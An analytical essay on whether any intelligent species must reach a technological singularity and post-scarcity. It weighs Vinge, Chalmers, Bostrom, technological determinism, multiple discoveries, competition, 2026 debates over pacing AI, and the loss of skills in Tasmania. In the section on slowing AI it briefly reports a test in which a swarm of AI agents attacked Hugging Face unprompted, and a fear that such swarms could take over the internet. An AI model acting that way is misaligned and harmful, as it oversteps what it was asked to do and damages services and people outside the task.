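# Does intelligence inevitably lead to a technological singularity and post-scarcity? The arguments and the objections

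## What the claim says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change so fast that existing models of the future fail. Post-scarcity is a condition in which everyone can have the basic goods of life, and most other goods, with little or no labour. Some writers think any intelligent species will naturally reach one or both. A thought experiment illustrates their view. Suppose humanity lost everything it has learned and built, but the survivors were as intelligent as people are now. On this view, the loss would delay technological progress but change little else. The survivors would rediscover farming and metalworking, then steam and electric power, then computers, until a later generation reached roughly the point where people are today, close to building machines more intelligent than themselves.

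That story combines two predictions, which Karim Jebari separated in a 2019 talk described in MichaelA's *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* (2020). One is about how likely civilisation would be to recover, and the other is about how closely the recovered civilisation would resemble one that never fell. A society could recover cities, writing and a large population and still never make a semiconductor.

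The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity" in this sense, described his own version of the restart in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). In this scenario, which he called the Wheel of Time, civilisation repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. Vinge thought this more plausible than the happiest future he could imagine without a singularity. But he left open whether full recovery was possible, and noted that people have "essentially one experiment to observe".

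Some defenders of the idea have a good deal at stake, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that nobody can realistically stop the development of powerful AI. He writes that powerful AI probably became inevitable as soon as people had the transistor, and arguably long before that, once they could control fire. Near the end he imagines "that this same story plays out on thousands of worlds", where a species learns to use tools, its technology grows exponentially, it faces industrialisation and nuclear weapons, and "if it survives those" it learns to make machines that think.

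Saying that AI was bound to follow the transistor assumes an electronics industry, a scientific establishment and a world economy with demand for faster computers. Saying that it was bound to follow fire implies that these were also inevitable several hundred thousand years ago. Amodei gives two reasons for his view. The first is that the recipe is simple, so AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. The second is competition, since if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. Both reasons support only the claim about the transistor, because neither shows that people who had only fire would one day have data and computation.

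Amodei's claim is also narrower than the whole thesis because he does not say that a good outcome must follow. He calls "powerful AI" probably inevitable, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks that whether a species then builds a flourishing society or destroys itself depends on its character and determination. He also thinks people can influence how quickly powerful AI arrives. "We must slow the pace", he wrote that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated the call but still described a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

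### What "singularity" and "post-scarcity" mean

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. In Ulam's paraphrase, the trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The passage doesn't mention thinking machines. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann worrying that "the present curiosities in science may cease" and that entirely different things may come to occupy people. Anyone who cites von Neumann as the first to predict the singularity should probably cite that remark too.

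Vinge changed the meaning of "singularity". In a short magazine piece of January 1983, reproduced in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He had used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel the year before. Von Neumann had been talking about progress too advanced to follow, and when asked about him in 2001, Vinge said that the older idea "was not quite the same thing". Vinge's idea depended on a particular cause, which was that technology makes something smarter than a human being, and after that the creative push no longer comes from people.

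Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) gives the fullest statement of the claim. It describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules" and lists four ways to reach it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might do so together with their users, people might merge closely enough with their machines to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

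Nothing in this definition goes to infinity. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained the name by analogy with mathematics, where a singularity is a place at which some regular behaviour breaks down, "Not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Others do mean infinity, though, and the philosopher David Chalmers sorted out the usage. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished

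- a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences;
- a core sense, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design better ones again (the "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965);
- a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence reach infinity at a finite date.

The strict sense is easier to grasp with numbers. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves AI systems running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, then three months. The total time is

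2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After n doublings, the speed is 2ⁿ times its starting value and 4 − 2²⁻ⁿ years have passed. Ten doublings make it 1,024 times as fast as at the start, about a day and a half before the four-year mark. At exactly four years the formula gives no finite speed, which mathematicians call a singularity.

That calculation depends on the assumption that each doubling will always take designers the same amount of work as the last. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out endless doubling, but argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a process that stalls at those limits could still leave people far behind. This seems right, but it replaces a claim about infinite growth with one about how much room for improvement there is and how quickly it can be used up.

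Such a process would produce superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers describes it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, leaving aside whether the system has conscious experience.

A post-scarcity society is one in which nobody has to work much, or at all, to be fed, housed, healthy and supplied with most of the other things people now buy. Some wants could still go unmet, and the definition does not require machines smarter than people.

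Vinge distinguished the singularity from post-scarcity. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he wrote in 1993. Without it, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This might happen if nobody could work out the software. Hardware improvements would then level off, leaving people with very powerful machines that never reached superhuman intelligence. The period would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In the 2007 talk he sketched a gentler version, close to post-scarcity without a singularity, in which population declines peacefully and everyone ends up with a high standard of living.

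A singularity could also happen without post-scarcity. Vinge thought human extinction was one possible result of the singularity, and Chalmers lists both an end to poverty and an end to humanity among the possible results of an intelligence explosion. A superintelligence might also create enormous wealth that a few owners keep. So even a successful argument for the singularity would not by itself establish abundance.

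### Possible, likely or inevitable

People who disagree about the thesis often have different versions of it in mind. The weakest version holds that a singularity, or post-scarcity, is possible, meaning that no law of nature rules it out. Chalmers makes a short argument of this kind for human-level machine intelligence. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so such intelligence is attainable, and people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it faster. Someone may well find this persuasive and still doubt that people will ever do it.

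A stronger version holds that the result is likely in our own history, given the chip factories, research laboratories and AI systems that already exist. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. If he is right, we have reason to think the result is more likely for this civilisation in this century, but we learn very little about whether a civilisation that had to begin again with stone tools would reach it.

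The strongest version holds that the result is inevitable from almost any starting point. The restart story and the picture of thousands of worlds both depend on this version. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes technology as a continuation of biological evolution that speeds itself up, because each advance attracts more resources and makes the next one cheaper. Kurzweil (2008) applies the law to other planets in *SETI*. He estimates that our species will need only about 250 years to go from sending messages on horseback to filling the solar system with intelligent machinery, so any other technological civilisation with a head start should be impossible to miss. Because astronomers see no sign of one, he concludes that there are no others.

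The inference is valid only if the law holds everywhere. Astronomers would see the same empty sky if technological civilisations were common but usually stalled. Kurzweil considers that they might all have destroyed themselves or chosen to keep quiet, and finds this not credible given how many there should be, but he does not consider that acceleration might stop.

Vinge's position shows how the claim that a singularity is possible can become the claim that it is inevitable. In 1993 he wrote, "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. In 2005 he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future that avoids catastrophe.

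Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and he names three kinds of defeater: disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Competition is a decent answer to the last two, because if one government bans the research or one company loses interest, a rival can carry on. It does not protect against disasters, and an arms race might well cause one. It also requires rivals with the wealth to compete and a clear idea of what they would gain, and a society that has just lost its industry has neither.

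Amodei gives a good warning against the strong version of the claim in the same essay in which he calls powerful AI probably inevitable. He criticises those who think that AI must inevitably turn on humanity, saying they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof and underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out wrong. The story that runs from fire to thinking machines is also very clean, and it could be wrong in the same way.

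### The links in the chain

Written out in order, the full thesis has seven steps.

1. People sooner or later make the inventions that nature allows, whoever they happen to be. Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful relative of this idea.
2. Knowledge accumulates faster than people lose it.
3. A society with enough knowledge industrialises, and one that has lost its industry does so again.
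4. Growth feeds on itself, so that each round of progress comes sooner than the last.
5. AI systems become good enough at AI research to design their own successors.
6. With cheap intelligence to do the work, economic output explodes.
7. The goods become so plentiful that scarcity ends.

For the outcome to be inevitable, each of the seven steps has to be close to certain once the earlier ones have happened. If each step had a 90% chance, for example, the chance of all seven happening would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At 99% each, it would be about 93%.

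A defender can reply that a civilisation may try again after failing. If each attempt has a 48% chance of success, three independent attempts give about an 86% chance of at least one success, and unlimited attempts make success practically certain. The argument is attractive because it treats failure as a delay. But it works only if the odds do not get worse with each attempt and someone survives to make the next one.

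Critics who call the thesis unsupported speculation object that its evidence comes from a single history, that its forecasts extend curves well beyond the data, and that nobody has watched a society restart from nothing or pass through the last steps to a singularity and post-scarcity. These objections are about the support for the claim, so they would stand even if the claim turned out to be true.

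## Whether inventions are bound to be made

The chain of argument starts from the idea that people sooner or later make the inventions nature allows. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a careful version of this idea, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. If "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", he conjectures, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

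By technology Bostrom means useful know-how that people pass on to each other, so language and double-entry bookkeeping count as well as tractors. His conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular devices. If people can one day cross an ocean in an hour, it doesn't matter whether they do it by rocket or in some vehicle nobody has thought of yet. The conjecture also covers only important, basic capabilities. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, drops that restriction and extends the claim to every capability the laws of physics allow.

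Bostrom compares obtainable capabilities to a large box and research effort to sand poured into it. Where the sand is poured determines where it piles up first, but the box will fill if the pouring continues. Funding choices therefore change the order in which capabilities arrive. A neglected capability comes later, by a roundabout route or because better instruments have made it easy to develop. Bostrom also explains how this conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that even endless effort never reaches it, or people might never get round to one they could have developed.

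The conjecture applies only if research does not stop for good. If some capability needs 1,000 years of unbroken research, and each year carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that research stops for good, the chance of getting there is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If 100 years of work is enough, the chance is about 90%. In the 1,000-year case, the capability would probably never arrive even if the conjecture were true.

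Bostrom takes several such futures seriously. Humanity might go extinct, or it might settle on a plateau, perhaps under a very stable government that watches its population closely and wants to keep things as they are. He also allows that a "re-run" of history might have had no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of invention. He notes, too, that people may obtain a capability without using it. Anyone who argues that survivors with stone tools would redevelop computers has to show that research would continue for long enough, which is only an assumption in the conjecture.

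### The argument from history

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will end up with much the same technologies, in much the same order and by much the same methods, whatever people choose now. This view is called technological determinism. It is a much bolder claim than Bostrom's, which left open both the order and whether research would continue at all. They compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and it ends with a job advertisement.

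Their argument begins with the way inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, and electric lighting required electric power. Together, these dependencies form a tree, which people explore but did not design.

Few people dispute that some inventions require earlier ones, but this constrains the order of invention less than it seems to. If there are two separate lines of five inventions, and each invention needs only the ones before it in its own line, people could make the ten in 252 different orders. Luke Drago makes the same point in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the Mechanize essay, with an example from war. People don't need bigger arrows before they can build bigger shields. Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, accepts that the internet could not have come before industry, but thinks that at any given level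 of technology people still have a lot of say in what comes next.

So Barnett and colleagues need evidence that people follow one path through the tree. They say that inventors who never met keep inventing the same thing, and that societies that had no contact come to resemble each other.

The best-known cases of the first kind include aluminium smelting, the telephone and the jet engine. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that the aluminium industry still uses, in which a current passes through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice of an invention still in progress) for an almost identical design. The patent office recorded Bell's filing as the fifth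 of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April.

Barnett and colleagues add a recent case, OpenAI's GPT-4. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They conclude that invention follows quickly when the prerequisites are there.

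### Counting multiple discoveries

For a century, sociologists have collected cases of several people independently making the same discovery, which they call multiples. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them, including sunspots, oxygen and the telephone, in their article *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They concluded that inventions depend less on particular geniuses than on the state of the surrounding culture. They argued that if the culture supplies the parts and enough able people are at work, somebody will put the parts together.

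Robert K. Merton took up the subject around 1960. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples and sorted them by the number of independent discoverers: 179 had two, 51 had three, 17 had four, and a few had as many as nine. Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. In a passage quoted by Barnett and colleagues, he called multiples "in principle the dominant pattern" in science and said that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. He suspected that many of those were really multiples, because scientists who learn that a rival has beaten them usually drop the work without publishing.

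Both lists came from histories and biographies, so they include only cases that a historian noticed and in which the historian decided that two people had found the same thing. Historians often decide this too readily. In 1959 Thomas Kuhn examined the dozen men whom historians credit with discovering the conservation of energy and found that hardly any two of them had said the same thing.

A bigger problem is that no list of multiples can include the things nobody invented. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested a way round this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined blindfolded men reaching at random for apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get two or three, and some get none. If each possible discovery attracts μ independent discoverers on average, the chance that exactly k people make it is

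P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. Under this formula the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3. Merton's ratio is 51/179, or 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. Putting that back into the formula gives

| Independent discoverers | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| One | 36% |
| Two or more | 21% |

On these figures, Merton's 264 multiples would be accompanied by roughly 450 discoveries that only one person made and more than 500 that nobody made. Many inventions could therefore be missed even when the list of multiples is long.

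This is a toy model, and its exact percentages are unreliable. Real discoverers don't search at random, and some discoveries are much more obvious than others. The model predicts almost no cases with six or more discoverers, while Merton found eleven, which suggests that a few discoveries were unusually easy to make. Correcting for this weakens the determinist's case, because it raises the estimate of how many discoveries everyone missed. The figures also describe a limited period of searching. If people go on searching until μ reaches 5, the share that nobody has found drops below 1%. As with Bostrom's sand, this result depends on the effort continuing.

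The discoverers also weren't very independent of each other. Bell and Gray both came to the telephone from the telegraph, where companies badly wanted a way to send several messages down one wire. Hall and Héroult could read the same chemistry and get their current from the same recently improved kind of dynamo. Whittle had applied for his jet engine patent in 1930, so the idea was on public record before von Ohain applied for his. This doesn't mean that anyone copied, only that each pair shared nearly everything except the last step.

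These cases show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had died in childhood, people would still have had telephones in the 1870s or soon after. But to learn whether the telephone was inevitable in a stronger sense, we would need to know whether it would have been invented without the telegraph companies, the patent office and the physics of the previous fifty years. Multiples can't show this, because the inventors in every pair had all of these.

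### Societies that never met

Comparing societies that developed separately should be a better test, since their inventors could not have read the same journals. Barnett and colleagues compare the Spanish and the Aztecs, whose societies had been separate for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519. Both societies irrigated and terraced their fields, laid out cities on grids around central plazas, used money, had a concept of zero and built large stone structures. Both had a monarch, hereditary nobles and officials who collected taxes. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

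The resemblance is real, and anyone who thinks that technology is pure accident has to explain it. It is also a list of resemblances, drawn up by people looking for resemblances. The Aztecs did not smelt iron, which people in the Old World had been doing for well over two thousand years, and they had no gunpowder or ocean-going ships. Some of the Spanish items were not Spanish inventions either. Spain got its zero from India by way of Arab mathematicians, and its alphabet from the eastern Mediterranean. So this is a comparison of two cases, the Old World and the New, and one of the two was thousands of years behind the other in metalworking. If both were climbing the same tree, they were climbing at very different speeds. (The several independent beginnings of farming are a better example of convergence, and a later section deals with them.)

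Barnett and colleagues also list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. It is a poor example because, as Drago points out, people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. They had no potter's wheels, and the Maya had no carts even though they built raised, paved roads, one of which ran almost straight for over sixty miles.

People in pre-Columbian Mexico made wheeled toys and had paved roads, but porters still carried their loads for centuries. The usual explanation is that they had no animals fit to pull a cart. Drago doesn't accept this, because people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and because the Incas had llamas, which they loaded with packs. The handcart point is a good one, but the llamas are less convincing because they lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from Mexico. Either way, the toys are hard to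 reconcile with the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place.

A determinist can say that Mexico City is full of wheels today. Drago replies that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, since any technology that people failed to develop could still turn up later. He also notes that foreigners brought the wheel there, and the spread of an invention differs from its independent invention. He objects similarly to the essay's use of the state as an example of convergence, since people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never formed states but organised themselves in other ways.

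### Why competition matters

Drago is partly right that Barnett and colleagues' claim is unfalsifiable. They first apply it to all technologies, but when they reach the awkward cases they narrow it to those that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". If the only way to know that a technology had such an advantage is to see whether people adopted it, the claim is empty. It becomes testable, though, if we judge the advantage beforehand and then look at what people did.

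The political scientist Allan Dafoe supplied the missing mechanism, which he called military-economic adaptationism, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Societies adopt different technologies, and those whose choices make them richer or stronger in war tend to conquer their neighbours, out-trade them or frighten them into imitation. Over time, the surviving societies end up with similar technologies, even if nobody planned it and many people disliked it. Dafoe thought much of the dispute depended on the scale of the analysis, because people's choices are easy to see in one laboratory over five years, but a study of a continent over five centuries will mostly find the choices that survived.

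This is a much better argument than the list of multiples, but selection only works when there are competitors. Japan's Tokugawa rulers unified the country and closed it to most foreign trade in the 1630s, and for two centuries its weapons changed little. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan set about catching up. Determinists can point to that outcome, but it took a foreign navy to bring it about. A world with a single government, or with only a few scattered survivors after a collapse, would have no such rival.

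Competition also varies with what people do about it. States can sign treaties, inspect each other and agree on common rules, and they do so more now than in 1500. Anyone who forecasts that technology will go wherever rivalry pushes it is assuming that rivals will get no better at making agreements. That may be true, but it is a prediction about politics, and the structure of the tech tree is not evidence for or against it.

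Drago also objects that people who think something is inevitable shouldn't need to recruit for it, as Karl Marx did when he called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to help start it. The objection doesn't fully succeed, because Barnett and colleagues say openly that people can choose whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. They think the outcome is fixed but the date is not. This is a problem for their view because the date can matter a great deal. A technology that arrives after people have learned to handle it may have quite different results from the same technology twenty years earlier.

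### Technologies that people turned down

Barnett and colleagues discuss four apparent tests of whether a society can refuse a technology and offer an explanation for each.

They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". Many countries ban it and nobody has openly done it. They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and that it has been feasible for only about one human generation, so the restraint proves little. One might question the first point, because a government that believed it could raise thousands of first-rate scientists by copying a few great ones would have a motive to start early, and as far as anyone knows none has. They are right that a generation is short compared with eternity, but it is not short compared with the delays people usually ask for.

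The United States nearly stopped building nuclear reactors. Barnett and colleagues say this was easy because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at about the same cost. The explanation is sound, but it implies that people can often choose whether to use a technology, since most technologies have some substitute. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France, a similarly wealthy country, still got most of its electricity from nuclear plants.

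Drago argues that people can also create the substitute. Fossil fuels had no good rival for a long time, but governments subsidised renewable energy for years until it could compete on cost. He calls this differential technological development, a deliberate effort to get the safer technology ready sooner.

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the real test of whether inventions are bound to be made, because nothing else does what they do, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The pressure to build them was strong. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would settle the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would not wait.

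But nuclear weapons have spread and been used less than their invention made possible. Bostrom says the superpowers' arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the world total is now around 12,000. Nine countries have the weapons, and dozens more could have built them. South Africa built six and dismantled them. Nobody has used one in war since 1945. This history supports the view that rivals in a desperate war will build a decisive weapon if they can, but it is bad evidence that people have no control over what happens next.

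In the 1990s the United States government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to read protected messages. Barnett and colleagues note that these efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. This is their clearest example of failed control, but encryption is also among the hardest technologies to control, because a program is easy to copy and one person can publish it. Nuclear fuel is much easier to control. Advanced AI lies somewhere between the two, since a thief could copy a finished model's file, but training a model takes enormous numbers of chips that only a few companies can make.

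Older attempts to stop technology from spreading also failed in the end. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. China kept silk-making from the West for centuries, longer than the industrial era has lasted so far, even though silk was hugely valuable. That ended around 550, when smugglers brought silkworms to Constantinople.

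On this record, people have restrained technologies when the benefits were slow to come, when alternatives existed, or when the key materials were scarce and easy to monitor. They have been poor at preventing the first appearance of technologies that offer a rival a quick and large advantage. Barnett and colleagues say roughly this about the hard cases, and it is a weaker claim than saying that civilisation's course is already fixed.

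### Slowing AI in 2026

In 2026 the leaders of the AI industry argued over the same question about their own product. In January Amodei called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". He reasoned that if one company or country held back, its rivals would carry on, which is a small-scale version of Dafoe's mechanism. He could see no way to enforce an agreement. He thought that a "slight moderation" was the most that was realistic, with democracies denying autocracies advanced chips and the machines to make them, and using the resulting lead of a few years to build more carefully.

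On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He was responding to the recent speed-up in progress and to an incident during a test, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, without being asked to. He feared that such a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. With current models, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

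His plan had three parts:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

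Amodei had changed his position, but by less than the headlines implied. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also reported his condition that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. He still believed that competition rules out a halt, but he now thought it leaves more room for pacing than he had allowed in January, provided outsiders can verify what companies do.

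Others in the industry had been moving the same way. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised the idea of slowing or suspending development in June, that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for a deliberate pace. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay.

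Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) listed obstacles, including that American companies might need antitrust waivers before they could set standards together. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". As a determinist would predict, each rival power refused to go first. Even so, by the end of November Amodei had welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents.

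His November essay asked for laws, including limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) described one possible limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, thought this was far too weak.

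Anthropic also delayed its own work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), it moved the pretraining of its next flagship model, the long first stage of learning from a vast body of data, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its safeguards were not good enough by January. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and had rivals close behind. The delay was very short, and the company could wait partly because few competitors were near enough to take advantage. But Amodei had written in January that if one company did not build the technology, others would do so nearly as fast, and in November he accepted that risk for the sake of a safer model.

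## How knowledge accumulates, slows and is lost

The second step of the thesis holds that knowledge accumulates faster than people lose it. The long record before writing gives this claim little support. Anthropic could delay a training run until January without forgetting anything, but for most of human history people could not assume they would keep what they knew if they paused their work.

The oldest fossils that anthropologists usually assign to our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. People began farming about 12,000 years ago and built the first steam-powered factories less than 250 years ago. So our species spent about 96% of its history hunting and gathering, and has had factories for less than 0.1% of it.

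Technology changed very slowly for most of that time. In a cave on the Indonesian island of Flores, archaeologists worked out how many blows it took to make each of 11,667 stone artefacts from layers covering some 95,000 years. According to the review *Complexity and technological evolution*, the median number of blows stayed the same throughout. The earliest toolmakers there were probably *Homo floresiensis*, a human relative with a brain about a third the size of ours, so the arrival of modern humans made no difference on this measure.

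Technology sometimes went backwards. *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the art and projectile weapons that archaeologists associate with modern behaviour go missing from sub-Saharan Africa between about 75,000 and 40,000 years ago. People in northern Europe gave up the bow and arrow towards the end of the last ice age.

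Researchers disagree about when people became as intelligent as we are. But even if that happened as late as 50,000 years ago, three-quarters of the time since then passed before anyone farmed, so intelligence alone does not explain when farming began.

### Copying and forgetting

Anthropologists use the term cumulative culture for knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. For example, making a bone-tipped arrow in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America, took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials. A clever person starting from nothing would be unlikely to work this out in a lifetime, so each generation had to learn it by watching the previous one.

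The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this into a model. In the version that Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, sets out, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy comes out worse than the original by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. But copies vary, by an amount β, and now and then a learner ends up better than the teacher through luck or experiment. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, and the next generation copies that one. With N learners, the average skill of the group changes each generation by

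−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 0.577 is a constant that comes from the shape of the error curve Henrich chose. Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel, which happens at a critical number of learners

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

Suppose β is 1 and there are two skills, a hard one such as building a seagoing canoe (α = 8) and an easy one such as making a plain wooden spear (α = 5). The units are arbitrary.

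| | Canoe | Spear |
|---|---|---|
| Critical number of learners | about 1,670 | about 83 |
| Change per generation with 4,000 learners | +0.87 | +3.87 |
| Change per generation with 800 learners | −0.74 | +2.26 |

If the group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, its spears keep improving but its canoes get worse every generation, until people settle for something simpler. Each extra point of difficulty (α) multiplies the critical number of learners by about 2.7, so a skill with α = 12 would need about 91,000.

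The model also weakens the determinist's argument from multiple discovery, because even an invention that people are bound to make may not last. In a group below the critical size, a gifted person might well reinvent the better canoe, perhaps several times over the centuries. But each time the next generation would copy it badly and it would be lost again, perhaps without leaving a trace for archaeologists.

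The philosopher Krist Vaesen found in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that Henrich's model largely held up when its assumptions were changed, but he was much more critical four years later. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, and that the link between population size and skill would disappear if people learned only from their parents or only copied the majority. They add that people with few good teachers can practise more.

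Henrich had anticipated the point about parents. He calculated that if learners copy the best person some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill rises or falls more slowly but the critical number stays the same. The link disappears only if nobody learns from anyone outside the family. That is a decent answer, but it leaves out practice and can't establish whether real societies fell below the critical number.

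### Tasmania

Henrich designed the model to explain one case, Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, over land that the rising sea covered between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The islanders then had no contact with the mainland until Europeans came. By then, in Henrich's account, they had lost or never developed bone tools, fitted winter clothing, nets, fish-hooks, barbed spears and boomerangs, and had only about 24 kinds of tool.

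There is archaeological evidence for some of this. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear from sites across Tasmania at about the same time. Stone tools, which are easier to copy, became finer. Henrich thinks isolation left Tasmanians with perhaps 800 people learning any one skill, too few to keep up the hard ones. He does not assume that Tasmanians were less intelligent, because every group in his model has the same abilities.

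Henrich argues against the idea that Tasmanians had no use for these things in a cold, wet place rich in seals and shellfish. Tierra del Fuego is colder still, he replies, and its people fished with nets, sewed skin capes and hunted with bows. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with the larger groups to their north.

Collard and colleagues dispute most of this. They traced the claim that mainland groups had "hundreds" of extra tools to a rough guess that combined the tools of several tribes. Counting only food-getting tools, by the same method for each group, gives 11 for the Tasmanians, 11 for the Tiwi (who live on islands off northern Australia), and 13, 15 and 16 for three other Aboriginal groups. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The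 Tasmanians who stopped making them still made bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters.

The counts support the critics' case less than the critics suggest. The Tasmanians' tools had 15 parts in all, against 32, 42 and 63 for the three better-equipped groups. Only the Tiwi, with 14, had equally simple equipment, and they also had little contact with the mainland, as Henrich would expect. The objection about bone points is harder to answer. If the Tasmanians had too few learners to keep up a skill as easy as making bone points, they should have lost their canoes first.

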